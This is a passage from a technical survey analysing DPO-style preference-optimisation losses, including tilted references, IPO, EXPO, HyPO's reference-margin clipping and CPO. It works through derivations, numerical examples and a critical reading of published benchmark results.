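Differences of scores satisfy both conditions. Conversely, if h satisfies both, let f(y) = h(y, y₀) for any fixed answer y₀ to the prompt. The cycle condition for A, B and y₀ gives h(A, B) = −h(B, y₀) − h(y₀, A). By swap consistency, −h(y₀, A) = h(A, y₀), so h(A, B) = f(A) − f(B). The tilted-reference equivalence therefore holds exactly when h is swap and cycle consistent, provided that W(x) is finite.

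Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for any function that changes sign when the two answers swap places, though they mainly study the log-odds of the annotators' choices. They define triangle-curl as the average squared sum around three randomly drawn answers, and show that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. A larger network reduces the error from limited capacity but cannot remove the error from triangle-curl. The same holds for a cyclic offset, because the network has to fit the label log-odds plus h.

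A penalty proportional to the difference in length passes the cycle test, but a flat penalty of 1 on the longer answer fails it. For answers of 100, 150 and 200 tokens, going from the longest to the middle one, to the shortest and back to the longest gives a flat-penalty total of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 rather than 0.

Ferrara and colleagues encounter a version of this in their experiments. Their theory assumes an attribute that each answer has or lacks by itself, but on MultiPref they count an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. Among answers of 100, 140 and 200 words, only the comparison of 200 with 100 triggers the correction, so the corrections around the three don't sum to zero. The correction may still accurately describe annotators who notice only large differences in length, and if it does, subtracting it recovers the right reward. But it no longer corresponds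 to any tilted reference.

The inconsistency matters in practice when prompts have several compared answers, or when the network generalises the rule to answers nobody compared. With only one pair per prompt, there are no triangles, so any swap-consistent offset can be written as a difference of scores on the training pairs.

### Recovering DPO when the correction is zero

A corrected loss should equal the DPO loss at some setting of its parameters or weights. Ferrara and colleagues recover the DPO loss by setting every annotator's bias parameter to zero, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* does so by setting every weight to one. A method without such a setting can still be good, but comparing it with DPO changes several things at once, so a better score doesn't show that the correction caused the improvement.

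Both the formula and the training procedure have to match DPO's. The reliability-weighted method continues training from a finished DPO run, so even with all weights fixed at one, it would take more steps than DPO. A fair baseline would continue DPO for the same number of extra steps.

This test is easy to pass, because multiplying any offset by a strength parameter is enough. Passing it gives experimenters a control condition, but it isn't evidence that the correction works at other strengths.

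### A finite optimum at a controlled distance

With a tilted reference, if r varies by at most R across the answers to a prompt and f by at most F, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the original model, πref, is at most (R + F)/β. This is because no answer's log-probability can rise by more than that amount.

The actual distance between the tilted and original reference models depends heavily on how common the favoured answers already are. Suppose f is 1 for answers with some attribute and 0 for the rest. At β = 0.1, tilting by f multiplies the attribute's odds by about 22,000, as does a shared annotator leaning of size 1. If half of the original model's answers have the attribute, the KL divergence of the tilted model from the original is only 0.69. If one in a thousand has it, the divergence is 6.4. Developers can estimate the divergence from samples of the original model before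 training, though a rare attribute needs many samples.

The effect of raising β also depends on whether β multiplies the offset. When f stays fixed, raising β weakens the tilt, and the optimum approaches the original reference model. Some methods instead place the offset inside the bracket that β multiplies, which keeps f/β fixed. Raising β then brings the policy closer to the tilted reference without removing the correction.

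No finite offset cures DPO's infinite optimum on a pair with only one label. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a 2024 method by Azar and co-authors, does cure it. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one,

(Δθ − Δref − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1, the best relative margin is 5 when annotators are unanimous and (2 × 0.731 − 1) × 5 = 2.3 when 73.1 per cent of them agree.

### A target that stays still

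Everything so far assumes that the reference and the offset don't change as the policy learns. If they do, each step minimises a different loss, and the process may have no optimum in the usual sense.

Suppose a developer trains DPO to its optimum, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats this with the same preferences. Each round adds Δr/β to the margin, so after n rounds the margin is Δref + nΔr/β. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 give the same margin as one round at β = 0.01, and the margin grows without bound as the rounds continue.

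If a partial update sets each new reference margin to a weighted average, with weight α on the latest policy's margin and 1 − α on the original reference's, the policy's margin converges to Δref + Δr/((1 − α)β). With α = 0.9, it ends up ten times as far from the original reference's margin as it would with a fixed reference and the same β.

In their 2026 work on sampling, Chen and colleagues study loops in which the policy also generates the answers for the next round. They prove that aggressive updates with mostly self-generated answers can oscillate forever when preferences are cyclic. When preferences follow a clear order, the same updates can collapse the policy onto a few answers. Other settings guarantee convergence, so a moving reference isn't always a mistake, but it needs its own analysis.

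A correction with trainable parameters can pass this test. Ferrara and colleagues train their bias parameters and the policy together on one fixed loss, although the labels don't determine the shared part of the bias. Reliability weights are harder to classify because the method recomputes them from the policy's current margins. These margins grow as the policy sharpens, so a fixed threshold would mark more and more labels as suspect. The method removes this drift in scale by dividing the margins by a robust estimate of their spread at each pass, but the weights still depend on the current policy.

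### Which tests a useful loss can fail

The swap test does not apply to IPO, because IPO assigns no probabilities to labels. IPO does have a finite optimum, which Chen and colleagues write in closed form. At this optimum, each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(q/β), where q is the answer's average chance of beating one drawn from the sampling distribution. The optimum therefore depends on the sampling distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that, even with a uniform reference, no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO gives the largest probability to an answer that beats every rival by a majority. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, however, IPO keeps the answers in the right order.

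A fixed constant margin is defensible on similar grounds. It preserves the direction of each preference and exaggerates its size, which some developers may want. But if training chooses the margin h, the optimiser pushes it towards minus infinity without learning anything, because lowering h reduces the loss on both possible labels. This can't happen when the two labels' probabilities sum to 1, because an offset that makes one label more probable makes the other less so. An offset therefore needs swap consistency if training estimates it, but not if a developer sets it by hand.

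A probabilistic reading also makes loss values informative. Wills and colleagues apply a standard result about the logistic loss to DPO, which shows that accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 guarantees accuracy within 14 percentage points of the best, and 0.001 within 4.5. Accuracy here means the "reward accuracy" of DPO training logs, taken over the whole population of pairs. Wills and colleagues caution that it doesn't measure the quality of generated answers. With a tilted reference, the bound applies to accuracy relative to the tilted model, not the original.

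An offset that violates cycle consistency can still give a valid probability for every pair, but no single policy can match all of those probabilities. A finite optimum, a stationary target and the recovery of DPO have little to do with probability, but they determine whether training reaches a reasonable policy and whether an experiment can show that the correction helped.

### Preserving what the reference model does well

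A loss can pass all six tests and still do something a developer wouldn't want, since DPO passes them when labels are mixed. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the desired behaviour. If the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, training should improve the model on the poor ones without changing how it responds to the rest. They call this preservation.

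One proposed ideal is a policy, written πBT here, that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). Its margin between two answers, meaning the log of the ratio of their probabilities, is therefore Δr. If 73.1 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, Δr is 1 and πBT makes A 2.7 times as probable as B.

The theorem covers every loss of the form

ψ(μ(πθ(y⁺ | x)/πref(y⁺ | x)) − μ(πθ(y⁻ | x)/πref(y⁻ | x))),

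where μ is any increasing function and ψ has a single valley. DPO uses a logarithm for μ and the logistic loss for ψ. IPO belongs to the class too, as do variants that replace the KL penalty with another divergence. Hu and colleagues prove that if minimising such a loss brings the policy closer to πBT on the bad prompts, it must leave a gap from πBT on the good ones.

The formal proof assumes that each prompt has one pair of answers and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model but are not unanimous. It compares a good prompt and a bad prompt with the same preference probability. The expected loss depends on the policy only through the difference inside ψ, and the best value of that difference depends only on the preference probability, so it is the same on both prompts. That value would have to be zero to preserve performance on the good prompt and non-zero to improve it on the bad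 one, so the loss cannot do both.

The 2024 statement of the theorem omits the assumption that two such prompts exist, and without it the theorem is false. In one counterexample, β = 1 and the reference model splits its probability evenly on both prompts. Annotators are also evenly split on the good prompt, but 73.1 per cent prefer A on the bad one. DPO then reaches margins of 0 and 1 respectively, both of which are ideal. In 2025 the same three researchers, with Lemin Kong, added the missing assumption in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. A large dataset will nearly always satisfy it at least approximately.

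The theorem proves only that the gap on good prompts isn't zero, but we can calculate its size from the population optimum. On a good prompt, Δref equals Δr, and DPO adds Δr/β to it. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 becomes 11, which raises the odds from 2.7:1 to about 60,000:1.

Whether this is damage depends on whether πBT is ideal. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is. A model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Hu and colleagues consider a prompt with two answers that people like almost equally. Maximising reward would always produce the slightly better one, while πBT would produce both. Proportional sampling seems right for matters of taste but wrong for matters of fact, and preference datasets contain both.

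### Strong and weak interpolation

The other criterion is how the optimal policy changes as the strength of the penalty varies. Under strong interpolation, the policy goes from πref at the strongest penalty to πBT at the weakest. Under weak interpolation, it also starts at πref but ends at a policy that always gives the highest-reward answer. Both definitions require the policy to "interpolate" between these endpoints but don't specify a path.

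DPO satisfies the weak criterion if every answer has some chance of winning each comparison, and IPO satisfies it even without that condition. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in the class they study satisfies the strong criterion. Such a loss multiplies the reference model's odds on a pair by a factor, so the result depends on the reference model unless the factor is infinite, in which case all the probability goes to one answer.

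The restriction to ratios of πθ to πref matters a great deal here. Consider DPO with the tilt f = −log πref, which passes the tests for a tilted reference as long as the answers have a maximum length. The quantity inside the sigmoid becomes βΔθ − (β − 1)Δref, and the optimal margin is

(1 − 1/β)Δref + Δr/β.

For β ≥ 1 this is a weighted average of the reference margin and the ideal margin. It equals Δr at β = 1 and approaches Δref as β grows, so it interpolates strongly. If the two margins already agree, it leaves them unchanged, so it also preserves good prompts. Ordinary DPO with a different reference can therefore meet both criteria, but only when β is at least 1, ten times the usual 0.1. At β = 0.1 the weights are −9 and 10, so the formula multiplies the reference model's errors by nine.

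### Early stopping and the link to RLHF

Hu and colleagues also question how well DPO's derivation applies to real training runs. The equivalence with RLHF assumes that the optimiser can choose any policy. Early stopping, weight decay and limited network size all restrict the choice, and the two objectives can then have different optima.

The proof uses two answers per prompt, a reference model that splits evenly between them, and β = 1. RLHF then minimises KL(πθ ‖ πBT), whereas DPO minimises KL(πBT ‖ πθ). Both are zero at πBT, so their optima can differ only if the policy cannot reach πBT. Suppose the network must give the first answer the same probability on two prompts, but πBT gives it 0.99 on one and 0.5 on the other. DPO then converges to the average of the two probabilities, 0.745, while RLHF averages their log-odds and converges to 0.909.

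In a simulation with three answers, Hu and colleagues added the same penalty, meant to imitate weight decay, to the DPO and RLHF objectives. The two policies agreed without the penalty and differed more as it grew. When each pair has a single label, DPO often relies on early stopping to be usable, but this restriction also weakens the argument that DPO solves the RLHF problem.

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, respond by deriving DPO without RLHF. They start from a simple Gaussian estimation problem and connect the result to methods for recovering signals from noisy data. The 2024 paper gives the details. Apart from a constant, the DPO loss on a pair equals

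log(exp(−βΔref) + exp(−βΔθ)).

In this form the reference term acts like an estimate of noise. When the reference model favours the rejected answer, the term is large and flattens the loss. The fading gradient on pessimistic pairs then looks more like a way to learn less from doubtful pairs than like a defect. Hu and colleagues argue that a loss should be judged by how it behaves under realistic constraints, regardless of how it was derived, and they don't believe that preferences are Gaussian.

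### The losses that Hu and colleagues propose

Their 2024 loss, TYPO, separates learning from labels and staying near the reference:

−log σ(Δθ) + λ KL(πref ‖ πθ).

The label term contains no reference model, and with enough mixed labels, πBT minimises it. Developers can estimate the KL term by sampling answers from the reference model and training the policy to imitate them. On a good prompt, the same policy minimises both terms, so it also minimises the full loss for any λ. As λ goes from zero to infinity, the optimum moves from πBT to πref.

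The 2025 paper keeps this loss under the name EXPO and adds a second version, which uses least squares to fit the policy's preference probability σ(Δθ) to the target λσ(Δref) + (1 − λ)p. Since p is unknown, training replaces it with 1 for the observed winner. This substitution leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Both versions have a finite optimum even with one label per pair. For example, if the reference model gives both answers equal probability and λ = 0.2, the regression target is a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. But neither version recovers DPO at any λ, and the regression version fails the cycle test when λ is strictly between 0 and 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and λ = 0.5, the target margin is 0.47 for each neighbouring pair and 0.80 for the outer pair. To be consistent, the outer margin would have to be 0.94, the sum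 of the two neighbouring margins.

The regression version may also have little effect on the pairs that most need correcting. Its gradient contains the slope of the sigmoid at Δθ, which is close to zero when the margin is large in either direction. On a pair with Δref = −47, the starting gradient is below 10⁻²⁰, so the pair contributes almost nothing unless the developer rescales the log-probabilities, for example by dividing them by length. On the same pair, the gradient weight of TYPO's label term is almost 1.

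Hu and colleagues confirm the theory in small simulations. With ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a very small λ, their loss recovers all three, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first answer. The preservation test is less fair to DPO. On its bad prompt, the ideal probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the reference model has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so it favours one of two equally good answers by 3 to 1. DPO keeps that ratio at every β because it doesn't change the margin between answers with equal reward. It also takes probability from the second answer, whose probability was already correct, which moves it further from the ideal in total variation. The simulation shows a real limitation of DPO, but it doesn't show the trade-off in the theorem, which concerns cases where DPO does improve the bad prompt.

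In the 2025 paper, both versions of EXPO beat DPO and IPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge. Both also gave somewhat more varied answers than DPO. Hu and colleagues report only the regression version for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.3% | 4.0% |
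| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| EXPO (regression) | 14.6% | 20.3% |

EXPO and DPO tie on the raw win rate, so EXPO leads only after adjusting for length. The DPO settings came from earlier work with a different batch size, which may have disadvantaged DPO. EXPO also differs from DPO in its loss shape, its use of the reference model and the scale of its margins, and no setting of λ removes those differences. The benchmark gain could come from any of them. The experiment also did not measure whether EXPO preserved good answers on prompts where the reference model was already strong.

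## Clipping the reference margin

If a negative reference margin makes the gradient fade too early, the simplest remedy is to replace the margin with zero. Yuan and colleagues do this in Hybrid-DPO (HyPO). Yang and colleagues derive the same loss from a constrained version of RLHF, but most of their experiments use a different correction called CPO. The evidence for clipping is better than the evidence for CPO, though weaker than HyPO's headline scores make it look.

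### Hybrid-DPO

HyPO changes one term in the DPO loss:

−log σ(β(Δθ − max(Δref, γ))).

The threshold γ is 0 by default. When the reference model already favours the preferred answer, this is the ordinary DPO loss. On a pessimistic pair the reference margin drops out, and the loss depends only on the policy margin. The gradient keeps its direction, and its weight becomes

σ(−β(Δθ − max(Δref, γ))).

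For a pair with Δref = −47 at β = 0.1, HyPO's weight starts at 0.991 and is still 0.5 when the policy is about to rank the pair correctly, while DPO's weight has fallen to 0.009 by then. At β = 0.01 the difference is much smaller, with HyPO's weight falling from 0.615 to 0.5 and DPO's from 0.5 to 0.385.

There is also a smooth version, which replaces the maximum with

γ + (1/α) log(1 + exp(α(Δref − γ))).

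A larger α gives a sharper corner. At the default α = 10, the smooth curve is never more than 0.07 above the hard one, which is negligible compared with reference margins in the tens. Yuan and colleagues found almost the same AlpacaEval 2 scores at α = 10 and α = 100, and a score about one point lower at α = 1.

As the threshold γ goes to minus infinity, HyPO turns back into DPO. If γ exceeds every reference margin in the data, the loss no longer depends on the reference model and instead uses a fixed required margin. Yuan and colleagues tried values around zero and saw little change, as expected when β multiplies a shift of a few units. A sweep towards large negative thresholds would have been more informative, because it would have moved gradually from clipping back to DPO.

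### A constrained objective that gives the same loss

Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and require the policy margin on every pair in the dataset to be at least γ, where γ > 0. They call the method E-CPOC, for conservative explicitly constrained preference optimisation.

Suppose a prompt has a single pair. At the constrained optimum, the usual condition on the margin gains a term M, which measures how hard the constraint pushes:

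β(Δθ − Δref) = Δr + M.

The standard conditions for constrained optimisation make M zero unless the constraint is binding. If the ordinary optimum, Δref + Δr/β, is already at least γ, then M = 0. Otherwise the margin ends up exactly at γ, and solving for M gives β(γ − Δref − Δr/β). One expression covers both cases:

M = β max(0, γ − Δref − Δr/β).

This contains the reward difference Δr, which nobody knows without a reward model. M shrinks as Δr grows, so Yang and colleagues set Δr to zero and use the largest correction that any pair could need. They then smooth the maximum and subtract the result inside the DPO loss:

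−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) − βΦ), where Φ = (1/α) log(1 + exp(α(γ − Δref))).

The loss therefore compares the policy margin with Δref + Φ. Writing Δref as (1/α) log exp(αΔref) and combining the logarithms gives

Δref + Φ = (1/α) log(exp(αΔref) + exp(αγ)) = γ + (1/α) log(1 + exp(α(Δref − γ))).

The right-hand side is HyPO's smooth clip. Without smoothing, the identity is Δref + max(0, γ − Δref) = max(Δref, γ). Any experiment on HyPO is therefore also an experiment on E-CPOC, which Yang and colleagues list as needing experimental validation.

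The derivation also shows two weaknesses of clipping. Setting Δr to zero corrects pairs that need no correction. With β = 0.1, Δref = −3 and Δr = 1, the ordinary optimum is already a margin of 7, but the clipped loss still raises the target by 3. The constraint also assumes that annotators never disagree. If the dataset contains both possible labels for a pair, no policy can satisfy the constraint, because it would have to prefer each answer to the other by at least γ.

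The recommended value of γ is odd too. Yang and colleagues prove that any positive γ gives their guarantee, but advise making it at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative reference margin in the data. Since the reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.69 and there are tens of thousands of pairs, γ would probably be well over 100. Almost every reference margin would then fall below the threshold, so E-CPOC would become a reference-free loss with a very large required margin.

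### Where the clipped loss leads

Compared with DPO, clipping at zero adds an offset of β max(0, −Δref) for one label and β max(0, Δref) for the opposite label. The two offsets sum to β|Δref|, so clipping fails the swap test whenever the reference margin isn't zero. The optimum under clipping is therefore not the DPO optimum for any tilted reference, and we have to derive it separately.

Let β = 1, and suppose the reference margin of answer A over answer B is −3. A label for A is pessimistic, so its loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the policy margin of A over B. A label for B agrees with the reference model, which keeps its margin of 3, so its loss is −log σ(−Δ − 3). If a share p of annotators choose A, the expected loss is smallest where

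p σ(−Δ) = (1 − p) σ(Δ + 3).

When the labels are evenly split, the two sigmoids must be equal, so −Δ = Δ + 3 and Δ = −1.5. For other shares, let k = p/(1 − p) and u = exp(Δ). The condition becomes a quadratic,

u² − (k − 1)u − k exp(−3) = 0.

With 80 per cent agreement, k is 4, u is 3.065 and Δ is 1.12.

| Annotators choosing A | DPO | Clipping | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.39 | −4.12 | −1.39 |
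| 50% | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| 60% | −2.59 | −0.48 | 0.41 |
| 80% | −1.61 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

When 80 per cent of labels favour A, clipping works as intended. The best policy with clipping prefers A, while DPO's best policy still prefers B. But when the labels are split evenly, clipping keeps half of the reference margin, and when 60 per cent favour A, the best policy with clipping still prefers B.

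HyPO matches DPO label by label, not pair by pair, as the 20 per cent row shows. Most annotators in that row agree with the reference model, but each dissenting label counts as pessimistic and gets the stronger gradient, which shifts the optimum slightly towards the minority.

For other values of β and Δref, we can replace the 3 in the equation with β|Δref| and measure the margin in units of 1/β. Setting Δ to zero then gives the share of labels that A needs before the optimal policy ranks it first. Under DPO this share is σ(β|Δref|). Under clipping it is

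2/(3 + exp(−β|Δref|)).

| β | Δref | Share needed under DPO | Share needed under clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3 | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | −3 | 57.4% | 53.5% |
| 0.01 | −47 | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| 1 | −3 | 95.3% | 65.6% |
| 0.1 | −47 | 99.1% | 66.5% |

Under clipping, a two-thirds majority is always enough to put an answer first, however confident the reference model is. Under DPO, the share needed approaches 100 per cent as that confidence grows. How much clipping changes which answer comes first depends only on the product β|Δref|, with little effect when the product is small and a large effect when it is large. Lowering β reduces this product, so lowering β and clipping are partial substitutes.

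Like a constant required margin, the clipped loss can set targets that no policy can meet. Suppose β = 1, 80 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C, and the reference margin is −3 on both pairs. The expected loss on each pair is lowest at a policy margin of 1.12, and these margins add up to 2.24 for A over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 94 per cent of annotators prefer A to C, and the reference margin for that pair is −6, so its expected loss is lowest at a margin of 2.71.

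### What happened when HyPO was tested

The most useful experiment isolates the effect of clipping. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chat data, then trained the resulting model on UltraFeedback with either DPO or HyPO. Both runs used that fine-tuned model as the reference, with β = 0.01 and the same learning rate. After one epoch, the policy ranked 55.9 per cent of held-out pairs correctly with DPO and 60.4 per cent with HyPO. The average policy margin on pessimistic pairs also rose faster and further with HyPO. Training took about seven hours with either method.

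In a direct comparison on AlpacaEval 2, the judge preferred HyPO's answers 55.9 per cent of the time (the match with DPO's ranking accuracy is a coincidence). The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the standard error from the choice of prompts is roughly 1.8 points. The advantage is probably real for these two models, but one run of each method doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

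Yuan and colleagues also compared both runs with a simple alternative, the DPO loss plus a small ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on preferred answers | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO, clipping only | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

These are solid gains for a one-line change, and they are larger than the theory implies at β = 0.01, where clipping raises the weight of a fairly typical pessimistic pair by only 20 to 30 per cent. If reference margins were as widely spread here as in Yang and colleagues' data, the increase would be smaller for most pairs. Part of the benefit may come from stronger gradients. A control that boosted an equal number of randomly chosen pairs would help to show whether it matters that the boosted pairs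 are pessimistic.

The headline system combines the clip with a reference model already trained with SimPO and a fixed margin of 10 subtracted from the policy margin. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were higher than those of every other method in the paper for all four starting models.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Full HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on chat data | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
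| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on chat data | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement over DPO of 41.2 per cent. That average also includes raw win rates and scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Low baselines inflate the average. For example, one of its components, a rise from 7.9 to 13.9 per cent, counts as a 76 per cent improvement.

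An ablation on the two Llama models shows how much depends on the extras. The figures below average the raw and length-controlled win rates.

| Version | Points below full HyPO |
|---|---|
| Without the fixed margin | 1.5 |
| Without the SimPO-trained reference | 4.1 |
| Clipping only | 4.2 |
| DPO | 8.9 |

Adding only clipping to DPO gains 4.7 points, slightly more than half of the full method's 8.9-point gain. The fixed margin adds almost nothing without the better reference model and 1.5 points with it, so its effect depends on the reference. The ablation omits the most obvious control, DPO with the SimPO-trained reference and the fixed margin but no clip, so we don't know how much clipping adds to the full method.

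The full system also beat DPO on a second preference dataset, on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and on Qwen-2.5-7B, by 5 to 10 points after adjustment for length. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, HyPO scored below the starting model in all four cases and below DPO in three, although Yuan and colleagues write that it maintains or improves performance on all their general ability tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.8 per cent before preference training to either 73.5 with DPO or 70.3 with HyPO.

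### CPO and its inverse probabilities

CPO, or constrained preference optimisation, has no hard constraint despite its name. Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to a weight c times the average policy margin over the dataset. (They write γ for this weight.) The derivative of a log-probability is an inverse probability, so the condition for an optimum on a single pair becomes

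β(Δθ − Δref) = Δr + c(1/πθ(y⁺ | x) + 1/πθ(y⁻ | x)).

With the policy's own probabilities in the offset, the correction would change as the policy learned. To keep it fixed, CPO uses the reference model's probabilities instead:

−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) − c(1/πref(y⁺ | x) + 1/πref(y⁻ | x))).

This derivation is seriously flawed because the objective has no maximum on a dataset with one pair per prompt. The bonus grows without limit as the policy's probability of the rejected answer approaches zero, while the expected reward and the KL penalty can both stay finite. The condition above therefore describes a local optimum at best. The term −c log πθ(y⁻ | x) is convex, which undermines Yang and colleagues' claim that the objective is strictly concave and so has a unique optimum.

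The formula is also unusable as written. For a 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token, 1/πref is e^200, or about 10^87, which is too large for the single-precision numbers common in model training. Even with higher precision, the offset would be so much larger than everything else in the loss that every pair would keep a gradient weight of 1 throughout training, whatever the reference margin. Without its gradient weight, DPO is essentially the crude method that produced strings of repeated words for Rafailov and colleagues.

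The experiments almost certainly did something else. Yang and colleagues varied c between 0.1 and 0.4, and the length-controlled win rate jumped from 26.3 to 32.6 per cent between 0.15 and 0.20. Under the literal formula, all of these values would give practically identical gradients. The paper doesn't say how the runs computed 1/πref. There are at least two plausible readings:

- **A constant offset.** An appendix proposes replacing the inverse probabilities with a constant and calls this the most practical form of CPO. If the constant is the dataset average, as the appendix suggests, it is still astronomically large. If a developer picks it by hand, using c = 0.25 in place of the average would give an offset of about 0.5.
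- **Probabilities per token.** With log-probabilities divided by length, 1/πref in the example falls to e, or 2.7. At c = 0.25, the offset would be about 1.4.

A constant offset would apply to every pair, not just the pessimistic ones. At β = 0.1, an offset of 0.5 can raise the optimal margin by at most 5, which would correct the ranking of only about 4 per cent of pairs if reference margins have the reported spread. The theorem that CPO ranks every pair correctly would also no longer apply, because it requires an offset large enough for the worst pair in the data. Anyone reusing CPO should check the released code before relying on the formula.

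All readings fail the swap test, because the offset is positive and the same size for both possible labels.

### Results for CPO

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the version of UltraFeedback labelled by ArmoRM. They give 90 per cent confidence intervals for Arena-Hard but none for AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard (90% interval) |
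|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1% | 24.6% | 28.9% (27.2 to 30.4) |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 23.5% | 30.0% (27.3 to 32.3) |
| CPO | 26.6% | 25.2% | 32.6% (30.7 to 35.0) |

On AlpacaEval 2 the three methods are too close to tell apart, since the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points. The Arena-Hard result is stronger because CPO's interval lies just above DPO's, though it overlaps SimPO's. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

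CPO had its largest advantage over DPO in the experiments with deliberately corrupted reference models. Its length-controlled win rates were 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent as the corruption increased, between 8 and 12 points above DPO's. Many more of its policy margins also crossed zero than DPO's. But these models had first learned to imitate rejected answers and were then trained on clean labels, so almost any loss that pushed harder against the reference model might have helped.

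Clipping did worse than CPO in one comparison by Yang and colleagues. Their baseline clipped negative reference margins to zero and otherwise left DPO unchanged, which is the simplest form of HyPO and also E-CPOC with γ at zero and no smoothing. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9 per cent, compared with 34.0 for CPO under the same judge. They conclude that an adaptive offset does more than prevent negative margins, but CPO's offset was not adaptive if the runs used a constant.

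This result doesn't directly contradict the HyPO experiments. The table has no DPO score from the same judge, so it shows that clipping did much worse than CPO but not whether it helped or hurt relative to DPO. The paper also doesn't report any tuning of β or the learning rate for the clipped baseline, while c = 0.25 was the best of seven values on the same benchmark. Absolute scores from the two papers can't settle the question, because their DPO baselines for Llama-3-8B-Instruct differ by almost 16 points.

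Length may be part of the explanation. A pair is more likely to be pessimistic when its preferred answer is longer, and clipping gives pessimistic pairs extra weight while leaving pairs with a shorter preferred answer unchanged. Clipping should therefore favour long answers. In the controlled HyPO run, the raw win rate did rise more (6.6 points) than the length-controlled win rate (4.5 points). But the clipped model that Yang and colleagues trained wrote shorter answers than their CPO model, so the evidence is mixed.

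### When the reference model is right and the label is wrong

Clipping assumes that the label should take precedence when it disagrees with the reference model. Yuan and colleagues concede that HyPO may amplify noise when the label is wrong.

Suppose one label in four is wrong, and these errors are independent of the reference model's mistakes. If 45 per cent of pairs are pessimistic, then the reference model ranks 60 per cent of pairs correctly, and 33 per cent of the labels on pessimistic pairs are wrong, compared with 18 per cent on the others. Clipping therefore shifts weight towards pairs with noisier labels, although two thirds of those labels are still right.

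If a better reference model ranked 80 per cent of pairs correctly, 57 per cent of the labels it disagreed with would be wrong. In general, most disagreements are label errors once the reference model is more accurate than the labels. This makes the headline version of HyPO slightly awkward, because it uses a stronger reference model but ignores that model's disagreements with the labels. In practice, reference models seem to be much less accurate than the labels when they rank pairs by total log-probability, though length effects make their real accuracy hard to judge.

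With many labels per pair the danger is limited, because a confident reference model still outweighs any majority smaller than about two thirds after clipping. With only one label per pair, there is no majority to count, and a wrong label on a pair with Δref = −47 starts with weight 0.991 at β = 0.1, about twice its weight under DPO. It keeps most of that weight until the policy is close to preferring the wrong response.

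*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach, giving less weight to labels that the policy's own margins make doubtful. When a label's weight falls to 0.5, the modelled probability of the label is 0.5 whatever the policy does, so the pair has no effect on training. HyPO treats a disagreement as a sign that the pair needs more training, while this method may treat it as a sign that the label is wrong. It does at least base that assessment on a policy that has already learned from all the other pairs through DPO, rather than on the original reference model alone.

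Neither approach is right for every dataset, and the existing experiments don't show when to use each. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report a test with deliberately flipped labels. The corrupted-reference experiment uses only a bad reference model with clean labels, which favours correction. Yuan and colleagues suggest adaptive thresholds or a learned rule for deciding when to clip. Either would need evidence about the label's quality, because the reference margin is the same whether the label or the reference model is wrong.

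### Changing the gradient instead

Two other 2026 methods also respond to a badly distributed training signal, but neither asks whether the reference model ranked the pair correctly.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) addresses rejected answers that are already very improbable. Lowering their probability further teaches the model little and can take probability away from good answers. The method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio of policy to reference probability by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate moves towards 0 as the answer's typical token probability falls, and training treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The reference model stays the same, but the gate also shrinks its term for the rejected answer. Unlike clipping, the gate changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size, because the preferred answer keeps its full log-ratio.

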